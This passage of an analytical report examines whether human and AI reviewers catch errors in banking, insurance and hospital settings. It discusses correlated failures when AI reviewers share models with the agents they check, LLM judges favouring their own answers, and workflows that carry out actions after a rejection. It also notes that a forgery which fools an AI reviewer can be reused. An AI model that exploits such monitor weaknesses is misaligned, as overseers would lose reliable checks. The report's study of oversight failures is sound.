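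Giving the agent and the reviewer different evidence is probably the most promising change. In these experiments, both models worked from the same question. If the agent reads the bank's supplier file and the reviewer looks up the supplier in a public register, a fraudster who alters the file will mislead only the agent, even if one company developed both models. A bank could test this arrangement by planting forgeries.

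Gorbett and colleagues also describe how auditors can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give both models a claim and its opposite, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. For the median pair of models on three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were. A bank could ask its two systems whether an invoice matches the order and, separately, whether it differs. This would not expose an altered supplier file, because both systems would give consistent wrong answers.

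### Judges that favour their own answers

A firm might also use one model both to propose actions and to review them. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested how models judge their own work, using 620 questions from practising doctors. Eight models answered every question, and then each ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. All eight favoured their own answers, by 0.3 to 2.9 places.

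Removing the scoring criteria did not reduce the effect, and showing the models' names reduced it only slightly. The judges probably responded to a familiar style or line of reasoning rather than to a name. They also ranked longer answers higher, by an average of 1.3 places for an answer twice as long. An AI reviewer might therefore approve more proposals from an agent that writes long justifications. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear whether the other judges' rankings reflected clinical quality more accurately.

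Earlier studies probably overstated how much AI judges favor their own answers. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge that cannot solve a problem may choose a wrong answer regardless of which model wrote it. They replaced the judge's own wrong answers with wrong answers from other models and checked whether the judge chose those less often. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

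A bank loses the same money whether a model approves a bad payment because it cannot detect the fault or because it favours its own work. But the cause affects the remedy, because a different model helps only if it can detect the fault. A bank that has to use the same model twice should at least start the review in a fresh session, since *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judge an action more leniently when it appears as their own earlier turn in the conversation.

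### The common-model objection

The FSB's June 2026 draft, which endorsed the use of AI to monitor AI, drew more than 100 responses. The FSB had warned that banks relying on the same models might behave alike in markets. MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation* objected that their controls could fail alike too, which it called "correlated control failure". If most banks test their AI systems with reviewers built on the same few foundation models (large general-purpose models that underlie other products), all of them could miss the same flaw at once. A bank's validators might work in a separate department, as supervisors have long preferred, but still use a GPT-based judge to test a GPT-based system.

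MSP Advisory wants the FSB to require an automated reviewer to come from a different model family from the system it reviews and, where possible, to have different training data and a different supplier. It also wants evidence that the reviewer sometimes disagrees. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation* similarly warns that effective challenge is "quietly dissolved" if the evaluator shares models, data or dependencies with the system it evaluates. US guidance on models excludes generative AI, so it requires none of this for generative systems.

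Stricter rules could bring business to both MSP Advisory, an advisory firm, and Certavixx, which promotes its own assurance framework. MSP Advisory's example of a bank whose second model caught errors the first had missed is a composite, not a record of one bank's results.

The experiments support the objection, because models from different developers share many errors, and large groups of them fail together more often than tests of pairs suggest. For the same reason, a bank that bought its reviewer from another supplier, as MSP Advisory recommends, might remove only a small part of the overlap in errors. MSP Advisory's example bank also used simple software, without a language model, to compare figures with the source documents. That check is likely to help more than changing suppliers, at least with errors that such software can detect.

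The example bank also investigated its AI reviewer whenever the reviewer's disagreement rate fell below a set level. This could reveal a reviewer that has stopped working, but a low rate is as ambiguous for an AI reviewer as it is for officers, so the bank would also need to test the reviewer with seeded errors.

### Tireless software and tired people

The usual reply to this objection is that an AI reviewer only has to be better than the realistic alternative, which may be an officer at the end of a long shift. None of these studies compared the two directly, but under the formula for two checkers, which one is better depends on each reviewer's miss rate and how strongly its misses correlate with the agent's. The table assumes that the agent misses 10% of forgeries. It uses Chen's correlation for models from different developers; the reviewers' miss rates and the officers' correlation are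 also assumptions.

| Reviewer | Reviewer's miss rate | Correlation with the agent's misses | Forgeries that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system from another developer | 10% | 0.46 | 5.1% |
| Rested officer | 20% | 0.2 | 4.4% |
| Tired officer | 50% | 0.2 | 8.0% |

The rested officer misses twice as many forgeries as the AI reviewer but adds slightly more protection, because the officer's errors overlap less with the agent's. When tired, the officer adds less protection than the AI reviewer.

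The case for an AI reviewer is stronger when there are more decisions than people can check. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, disagreement between two models revealed about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. Suppose an AI reviewer flags the same share of errors among 10,000 payments a day, of which 100 are wrong, and also flags 5% of the correct payments. It would flag about 535 payments, including 40 wrong ones. If officers can examine 600 payments a day and catch 90% of the errors in them, they would stop about 36 wrong payments by starting with the flagged ones, compared with about five by choosing 600 at random.

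Both systems approve the other 60 wrong payments, so neither flags them. The officers should therefore spend their remaining 65 examinations on undisputed payments. Over 20 working days they would find about seven of these errors, enough for a rough estimate of how many wrong payments both systems approve.

An AI reviewer does not tire, but it repeats its mistakes. A fraudster who finds one forgery that it accepts may be able to reuse it, whereas a tired officer's lapses are hard to predict. However, a bank can run hundreds of seeded forgeries through an AI reviewer in a separate test system, at little cost and without touching a real payment. It should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model. The bank should also let the reviewer look things up, since the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught none of the planted errors when it could not do so.

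### Whether software carries out the decision

Any reviewer, human or AI, protects customers only if a rejection stops the action. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three current models in a simulated shop. Each model went through the same 100 cases twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection, and the researchers checked what happened to the orders. The models completed 293 of the 300 approved actions and carried out none of the 300 rejected ones. With only 100 rejections per model, each could still have a failure rate of up to 3.7%.

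The software around the models was less reliable. Of 59 publicly shared automation workflows that Deng and colleagues could compare, four carried out an action after it was rejected. In a demanding test, one framework for running agents blocked every rejected action but failed to carry out half of the approved ones. The researchers deliberately looked for difficult cases, so these rates do not estimate how often approvals fail in working businesses.

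The share of wrong payments that a gate stops is the share the reviewer rejects multiplied by the share of those rejections that the software enforces. An officer who rejects 90% of wrong payments stops none of them if the workflow ignores rejections. That officer could still be independent in all four senses, pass every seeding test that counts only recorded decisions, and have a healthy override rate in the log, even though the bank sent all the wrong payments.

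All four faulty workflows contained an approval step, so an auditor who checked only for that step would have passed them. To find the fault, the auditor has to compare the list of rejections with the payments that went out. Similarly, when an insurer's physician overturns a proposed refusal, the insurer needs to check that the refusal letter was not sent and that the approval for treatment was. If the software stops the letter but never issues the approval, the stroke patient is still waiting for a bed.

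## What observation of working review systems shows

Nurses in an Australian children's hospital carried out more than 90% of the medication double-checks that hospital policy required, but only about 1% of the checks were independent. Researchers had to observe the nurses on the wards to find this out, because the nurses' signatures would not have shown it. Most published figures on insurers' refusals of care come from appeals, which few patients file and which are a poor guide to how often insurers are wrong. Early figures from AI approval gates are even weaker evidence, because they count approvals and interventions rather than errors caught.

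### Double-checks on hospital wards

Many hospitals require a second nurse to verify certain drugs and doses before the first nurse gives them to a patient. This check is an approval gate without AI. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients.

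The hospital's policy called for an independent check of most medicines. The observers recorded a check as "primed" if the first nurse shared information that might influence the second, for instance by holding out a syringe and announcing the dose.

| Second check, where policy required one | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

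An auditor who checked only for a second signature would probably have reported compliance above 93%. A nurse who has just heard the answer is in much the same position as a payments officer who sees the agent's recommendation on opening a case.

To find errors, a reviewer compared the observations with the patients' records without knowing how the nurses had checked each dose. Where policy required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11% lower when nurses did one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher. Westbrook and colleagues conclude that primed checks were no better than a single nurse's check. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the interval includes a moderate benefit. The study also included only 36 independent checks, far too few to judge whether they work.

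For another 1,577 doses the second check was optional, and nurses requested it for 26% of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower with a check (5% to 46% lower). A nurse who asks for a check because a dose looks odd may well get a careful one, while a compulsory check on nearly every dose becomes routine. But nurses asked more often when they weren't multitasking. Errors may be rarer at those times anyway, and statistical adjustment probably can't remove every such difference.

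Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The nurses knew someone was watching, so they may do worse in ordinary practice.

Other hospitals' results are hard to compare with these. In the 2019 systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies, in which staff carried out between 52% and 97% of required checks. Only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only whether the checks took place. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

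A later review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), examined why nurses skip or weaken the checks. It describes observations at a British children's hospital, where nurses completed 11 of 15 checking steps at least 90% of the time but independently checked the dose calculation in fewer than a third of cases. Recalculating a dose takes more thought than reading a label, and it is also where a second nurse is most likely to find a mistake.

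In a survey of 48 nurses in that review, 85% named interruptions as a barrier, 83% named staff shortages and workload, and 65% said a second nurse was often unavailable. Nurses in other studies said they checked more carefully when they had less confidence in their colleagues, as economic theory predicts when two people can each leave the work to the other. Nurses also said that junior nurses hesitated to challenge senior ones, which is a problem of organisational independence even if neither nurse formally manages the other. These are nurses' own accounts, so they help explain why checks fail but do not show how often each cause leads to a failure.

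Simulations can show what happens when an error reaches the second nurse. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still correctable when the double-check began, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step and passed it. Reminders to complete every step might have helped with some of the other 15 errors, but these 14 needed a better check. A simulated emergency is harder than an ordinary shift, but staff also skipped steps in a calmer exercise, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, where they completed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check.

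### Reversals on appeal

Health insurers produce far more data on their decisions than hospitals do on double-checks, partly because US regulators require it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, covers requests for approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the US health department's internal watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, covers requests to move patients into skilled nursing facilities, where many people recover after a hospital stay. The watchdog's figures come from 19 insurers with about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026).

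| Requests | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals as a share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 (KFF) | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, Medicare Advantage, June 2024 (HHS Office of Inspector General) | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Original Medicare, selected services, 2022 (KFF) | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

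KFF's figures count partial refusals and partial successes. The low success rate of appeals in original Medicare does not prove that its reviewers are more accurate, because they handle a short list of services prone to overuse, and a doctor can often resubmit a refused request with better paperwork instead of appealing.

Results also vary widely between insurers. In the companion report, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, insurers reversed 43% of appealed refusals to cover inpatient rehabilitation, the kind of stay that the stroke patient's doctor requested. The rate ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers. Any differences among their patients are probably too small to explain that gap.

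Refusal rates also differed by contractor. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers decided requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. The inspector general asked CMS to collect data on individual requests, including which contractor decided them. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, which remains open.

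These appeals are a weaker outside check than they appear, because the insurer decides them. In Medicare Advantage, an outside reviewer sees a case only if the insurer upholds its refusal. Of 1,000 refused nursing-facility stays, patients appeal 180, insurers reverse 171, and only nine reach the outside reviewer. If the reviewer reversed three of those nine, the 33% reversal rate would look modest only because insurers had already reversed nearly all the others. If insurers reversed none, all 180 would reach the same reviewer, who might reverse most of them. Reversal rates at independent review organisations therefore depend heavily on which refusals insurers have already reversed. In recent years, roughly 70% of patients who applied for California's independent review received the care they asked for, including those whose health plan gave in before the reviewer ruled.

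Outside review may influence cases that never reach it. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. Of the three, only Medicare Advantage automatically sends every refusal upheld on appeal to an outside reviewer, and the inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers consider the first appeal more carefully. The three markets differ in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence of such an effect. The 67% is not comparable with the previous year's 80.7%, because it covers fewer insurers and leaves out urgent requests.

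### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

If insurers reverse 95% of the refusals that patients appeal, it is tempting to conclude that 95% of refusals are wrong. But the share of all refusals that are wrong is

a × w₁ + (1 − a) × w₂

where a is the share that patients appeal, w₁ is the share of appealed refusals that are wrong, and w₂ is the share of unappealed refusals that are wrong. Appeals reveal a and give a rough idea of w₁. They reveal nothing about w₂, which applies to 82% of the nursing-facility refusals.

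Suppose for now that every reversal corrected a wrong refusal and that every refusal the insurers upheld was right.

| Unappealed refusals that are wrong (w₂) | All refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 100% | 99% |

The appeals data are consistent with every row. For Medicare Advantage as a whole, where patients appeal less often, the possible range is even wider, from 9% to 98%.

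One reason to expect w₂ to be lower than w₁ is that appeals take work, and a doctor with limited time will mostly pursue the ones that look winnable. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or do not know that they can. A stroke patient who has to leave hospital tomorrow may accept a cheaper place instead of waiting for an answer. The balance between these effects probably differs between services, so an estimate from one can't simply be applied to another.

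Even w₁ is uncertain. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a refusal because the first request lacked a required document. In that case, the insurer's physician could have been right to refuse based on the original file. If a third of the nursing-facility reversals happened for this reason, the lowest possible error rate would fall from 17% to about 11%.

An insurer might also grant appeals without examining them. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility refusals, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* in Becker's Payer Issues. Nearly all of the refusals could have been wrong, or the insurer could equally be giving way to anyone who objects, in which case the result of an appeal is weak evidence of whether the request had merit. Both explanations reflect badly on the first review, but the remedies differ. More careful physicians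 would help if the refusals were wrong. If the insurer gives way to anyone who objects, it may be gaining from the patients who never do, and somebody would have to reopen their files.

### Reopening a random sample

The best way to estimate the error rate is to draw refusals at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and judge them again. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did this with refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. The office drew 250 refusals of advance approval and 250 refusals to pay for care already given. According to Pandya, 247 of the first group and 183 of the second remained after the office removed ineligible cases.

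Experts in Medicare's coverage rules read every file. They sent a physician 162 cases that depended on whether the care was medically necessary. If that physician thought it was, or was unsure, a panel of three physicians discussed the case and reached a joint conclusion.

They found that 13% of the refused requests for advance approval met Medicare's coverage rules. A simple random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. If that week was typical, these insurers refused about 85,000 requests that met the rules in a year. Among the refused payments, 18% met both Medicare's rules and the insurers' own billing rules.

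In an earlier study of 2014 to 2016, the inspector general found that insurers reversed about 75% of the refusals that patients and providers appealed. Using that figure as the error rate, instead of 13%, would have overstated it more than fivefold. Counting only the refusals reversed on appeal, however, misses many errors. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 1.5 million requests for advance approval and reversed 86,193 of them on appeal, or about 6%. If 13% of refusals were wrong that year too, more than half of the wrong ones stood.

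The files also showed why the insurers had gone wrong. One insurer's criteria allowed only one walking device every five years, so it refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome who had received a cane within that period. Medicare's rules contained no such limit, and the physicians judged that the patient couldn't walk safely with a cane. Even a careful second physician at the insurer would probably have applied the same criteria and refused the walker again. The inspector general's team found the error because it checked the refusal against Medicare's rules.

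Many of the payment refusals had simpler causes, such as a programming fault in a computer system or an employee overlooking a document. After the inspector general asked about one refused claim for $108, the insurer found that the same programming fault might have affected 163 others.

The review's experts knew why the insurer had refused each request, so the review was not blind, and they relied on records the insurers supplied. A finding for the patient usually required three physicians, but one confident physician could decide for the insurer, so the 13% figure is more likely to be too low than too high, at least on questions of medical need. The inspector general also could not tell whether CMS would have allowed some of the refusals based on insurers' own criteria.

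The figure is also old. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to follow original Medicare's coverage criteria where these are fully established, which should have removed some of the errors. The inspector general's two 2026 reports analyse refusals and appeals, so they can't show whether the error rate has fallen. CMS reviews samples of refusals in its annual audits, but in 2022 it did not calculate what share were inappropriate.

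Insurers could commission random reviews themselves. UnitedHealth published a review of its medical policies in November 2026, but *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) points out that it examined how the company develops its criteria, not how staff apply them to patients. In auditing terms, the company tested the design of its control but not its operation. Such a review might have caught the rule about canes and walkers, but would not have caught an employee who missed a document.

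### Figures from AI approval gates

None of these appeal statistics separates refusals that began with an AI recommendation from other refusals. In 2025 the median insurer response time was about one day in all three markets that KFF studied, but this covers the whole period from a request's arrival to the decision, so it doesn't show whether a physician spent ten seconds or 20 minutes on the file. The median also includes approvals, many of which software may issue by itself.

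The figures also don't show what happens to reviewers as volume grows. Medicare Advantage insurers handled 6% more requests in 2024 than in 2023, and the share they refused rose from 6.4% to 7.7%. A regulator would need to know how many physicians reviewed those requests, and for how many hours, to learn whether heavier workloads contributed to the rise.

Software companies can measure approvals more precisely, because their products record every click. In early 2026, Anthropic published figures on Claude Code, a coding agent that asks its user for permission before certain actions. Users approved 93% of these requests. New users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

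This looks like a move from approving each action to monitoring the whole process, a change some financial regulators expect for AI agents generally. It may be sensible for a programmer who can undo a bad edit, but it is much less reassuring for payments. The person who approved the action had also given the agent its instructions, so there was no segregation of duties, and a 93% approval rate is as ambiguous as any override rate.

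In a narrower study, *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026), Zafin, which sells software to banks, reports on its use of its own product. AI agents worked on 49 feature requests in two Zafin programs, and people could review the work at three gates: when a request arrived, after the agent had planned the work, and when the result was ready. Staff intervened an average of 2.9 times per request, with a median of two.

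An intervention in this study could be a correction or an answer to the agent's question, so the figure isn't an override rate. Daya and colleagues do not report how often reviewers rejected a plan or a result, how long they took, or how many faults were found later. They state that all governance controls remained intact. This means features such as access limits, logs and review gates stayed in place, which would be true even if a reviewer had approved every result without reading it.

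All six authors work for Zafin. Zafin's developers and their supervisors estimated the main reported saving, a 53% cut in effort, by judging how long the work would have taken without AI. The authors rightly present their results as descriptive, not as proof of cause. The study is reasonable evidence that a company can build review gates into an agent's workflow and that people will use them, but it offers no evidence on whether those people catch errors.

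Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders and industry observers fear inattentive workers will miss the mistakes of AI models that are usually right.

### What institutions say they do

Surveys reach many more institutions than observers can, but they collect the institutions' own descriptions of what they do. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, received answers from 118 firms for their 2024 survey on AI. The firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but that only 2% were fully autonomous. These figures describe how firms designed their systems, so a system would still count as less than fully autonomous if an officer approved every decision within four seconds.

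The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organisation of US state insurance regulators, reported in 2025 that 84% of 93 health insurers in 16 states used AI in some way. That figure does not measure how well anybody reviews the AI, and insurers have a reason to describe their controls favourably to their regulators.

Questions about specific tests are more informative, because a hospital either ran the test or did not. Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, of which 65% used predictive models. Of the hospitals using models, 61% said they had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% said they had tested them for bias. Even by their own account, a large minority relied on somebody else's evidence that the models worked. Neither kind of test assesses the doctors who act on the models' advice.

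Surveys are a particularly weak guide to whether a check reduces errors. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, 34% of 89 Italian neonatal units said that a second nurse checked the preparation of every drug, 38% said that a second nurse checked only high-risk drugs, and 27% had no second check. Units that checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that checked everything. But units with no second check did not report significantly more errors than units that checked everything. If the checks explained the difference, units with no second check should have reported the most errors. The units probably differ in how readily they notice and report mistakes, and a second nurse may reveal more errors as well as prevent some.

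Observed practice can fall far short of stated policy. The Australian children's hospital could truthfully have told a survey that it required independent double-checks for most medicines, but observers saw only 36 such checks in 3,563 doses. A regulator surveying banks or insurers would therefore learn more by asking how many known errors they gave reviewers as a test in the past year, and how many the reviewers caught, than by asking whether a human reviews the AI's decisions. The answers would also show which firms ran no such tests.

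## Cases in which review existed on paper

JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a faulty risk model in 2012, and the audit firm BF Borgers issued audit reports for years without the second review that auditing standards require. The bank's own task force and a US regulator established those failures. Two other cases, at the insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth, rest mainly on journalism and lawsuits, and the companies dispute them. In all four cases, a simple audit test could probably have identified a possible problem well before anyone outside the firm did.

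### JPMorgan's risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, the unit that invested the bank's spare deposits, held huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies default. The bank limited such positions using value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio is likely to lose in a day. In January 2012 the unit's trades pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit. The unit had been developing a new VaR model that showed about half as much risk. The bank's Model Review Group had to approve the model before the unit could use it, and did so at the end of the month.

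The Model Review Group was outside the investment office, so on paper it was organisationally independent. The task force reported in January 2013 that the investment office had pressed for a quick decision. It found some evidence that the reviewers hurried as a result and may have been readier to overlook flaws. The reviewers considered the spreadsheet-based calculation error-prone, but they approved the model on the understanding that the investment office would automate the process, which it never did. They also required only limited back-testing, which compares a model's estimates with the gains and losses that followed.

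After abandoning the model, the bank discovered that a spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of by their average. If a rate rises from 90 to 110, the correct result is 20%, but the spreadsheet would give 10%. This error probably halved the volatility used in the risk estimate. The task force could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet, so the reviewers may have had no chance to find it in January. But they could have refused to approve a process that made such errors likely.

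The investment office's own risk managers should have noticed that measured risk had fallen while the positions grew. Some did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge the unit. The unit's risk committee met infrequently, and its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Democratic and Republican staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, criticised the bank's federal supervisor, the OCC, for failing to discover the trades and investigate them properly, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013).

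Journalists exposed the positions in April 2012, when they reported that a London trader was making bets large enough to move the market. Several banks on the other side of the trades were also disputing JPMorgan's valuations. On 10 May JPMorgan returned to its old model and restated the unit's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million.

The losses reached at least $6.2 billion, and in 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay US and UK regulators about $920 million in penalties. International Business Times UK's *JP Morgan Earnings* quotes Michael Cavanagh, the head of the task force, blaming "sloppy implementation" and saying the bank had since strengthened its model review group. By April 2013 the bank had moved to at least its fourth model for the portfolio since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013).

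A stricter model review might not have prevented the whole loss. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, said that the traders "ignored limits on risk-taking", so they may not have stopped because of a higher VaR figure. But rejecting the model would have left the old one in place, and senior managers would have found its warning harder to dismiss.

### Cigna's batches of refusals

Cigna's PxDx system checked whether the diagnosis on a medical bill was one for which Cigna would pay for the procedure. If not, the system sent the claim to a Cigna medical director, a physician who had to sign the refusal. The patient had usually already received the treatment, so a refusal left the patient or the doctor with the bill.

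In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's physicians signed refusals in large batches without opening patients' files. They refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* (Becker's Payer Issues). A former Cigna physician told the reporters, "We literally click and submit," and said that 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

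Because 1.2 seconds is an average, the physicians may have reviewed some claims carefully, but not many. At that rate, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours in total. If reading a file takes two minutes, the physicians could have read at most 3,000 files in that time, or 1% of the total, even if they spent no time on the other claims. Reading all 300,000 would have taken 10,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It denied that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. Its explanation of approvals is plausible, but it does not explain what a physician's signature added to a refusal. The reported times are strong evidence that the physicians did not examine the files, but they do not show how many refusals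 were wrong. Many may have been correct under patients' policies, because a missing or mismatched code can be a good reason not to pay.

If the reporting is right, the physicians lacked two kinds of independence. They worked for the company that saved money when they signed a denial, and they saw the software's conclusion without the evidence behind it. A later ProPublica article, which Physicians for a National Health Program republished, describes pressure to work quickly in other Cigna reviews. Dashboards from early 2022 listed handling times of four minutes for an advance approval request and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision. Debby Day, a former medical director, recalled colleagues complaining that they could not do the work well in four minutes.

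A former Cigna official who helped design the system told ProPublica that the team had thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but the legal department approved it before it began. State insurance regulators were the obvious outside check, since many states require an insurer's medical directors to review patients' files. Yet Cigna used the system for more than a decade before journalists obtained its internal records. Insurance executives told ProPublica that similar systems had existed across the industry.

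Patients filed a class action against Cigna in July 2023, alleging that it broke a California law requiring it to examine claims individually (Associated Press, 2023). In May 2025, a Georgetown Law litigation tracker still listed the case at the written argument stage, with no judgment on whether Cigna's reviews were lawful. California legislators passed their law on physicians' decisions in 2024.

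### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage insurers. Its nH Predict program estimates, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home, based on similar past patients. A physician must approve any NaviHealth decision to end coverage for a stay.

According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but cannot refuse it. When a coordinator cannot establish that a stay is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are licensed physicians. The company states that the directors decide each case individually on Medicare's criteria and do not rely on nH Predict.

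In 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported on how NaviHealth managed nursing-home stays. *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024) says the company set a target for case managers to keep stays within 3% of the days its program projected, and later narrowed it to 1%. Even when employees argued that a patient needed longer, the physicians deferred to the program. *Denied by AI*, STAT's summary for the Online Journalism Awards, adds that employees who did not stay close to the predictions risked losing their jobs.

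For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. STAT describes the target as an overall one, so managers may have applied it to many patients together. In that case, a coordinator with 100 such patients would have had a margin of about 17 days for all of them. Two patients who each needed nine extra days would have used it up, unless others left early.

The alleged pressure fell on the coordinators, who cannot refuse care but decide which cases reach a physician. UnitedHealth acknowledges that they use nH Predict to help schedule the reviews at which they either extend coverage or refer the case, so a prediction can influence when a physician is asked to consider ending a stay. If STAT is right about the target, the coordinators lacked financial independence. The physicians lacked informational independence if they deferred to the program, as STAT also reports.

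STAT's articles, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, describe two patients' cases that reached a judge. In one, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, entered a nursing home in 2019 with a predicted stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer, a NaviHealth client called Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. Two days earlier, a NaviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that she no longer qualified. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her the money. This record is hard to reconcile with NaviHealth's statement that it does not use the program to decide coverage, although it concerns one patient and predates UnitedHealth's purchase of the company.

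In the second case, UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for Dolores Millam's nursing home in August 2020, a couple of days after the predicted end of her stay. She had a broken leg, could not put weight on it, and needed a mechanical lift to move. Her family appealed to the insurer and then to Livanta, an outside review organisation, and lost both appeals. In November, a judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to pay the full bill, which had reached almost $40,000.

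Livanta was organisationally independent of the insurer and had the patient's file, so it should have noticed that something was wrong. It may have misjudged the patient's need for skilled care without the program causing the error. UnitedHealth also has an internal AI Review Board. The government did not check the program's accuracy or fairness, according to STAT, and NaviHealth had published no study of the program's performance. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents patients, told the reporters that she often found the program's report only after filing a legal complaint.

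Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of their seven claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. It let two contract claims proceed, on the ground that UnitedHealth's policy documents promised that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about care. A court assumes at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling is not evidence for them.

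The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90% of UnitedHealth's denials are overturned on appeal. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) notes that a version of this figure circulated online in September 2026 as a "90% error rate" for the program, but the success rate of appeals cannot establish an error rate.

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much of what an auditor would ask for. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers records of how the coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined, as well as the AI Review Board's records on nH Predict. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the program's source code or data. The judge cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth. The increase is a reason to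 look further, but it could have other causes. The judge did not decide whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

The plaintiffs say they overpaid for their insurance and want compensation, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). On their theory, members paid partly for a review by clinicians, so members who didn't get a real review overpaid even if their refusals were correct. UnitedHealth wants to use the filed-rate doctrine as a defence, which can bar claims that challenge prices filed with a regulator. On 1 September 2026 the court allowed it to add that defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action or whether UnitedHealth broke its promise.

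### BF Borgers' missing reviewers

Before an audit firm can issue a report on a US-listed company's accounts, a qualified accountant from outside the audit team must review the team's main judgements and approve the report. Auditors call this an engagement quality review.

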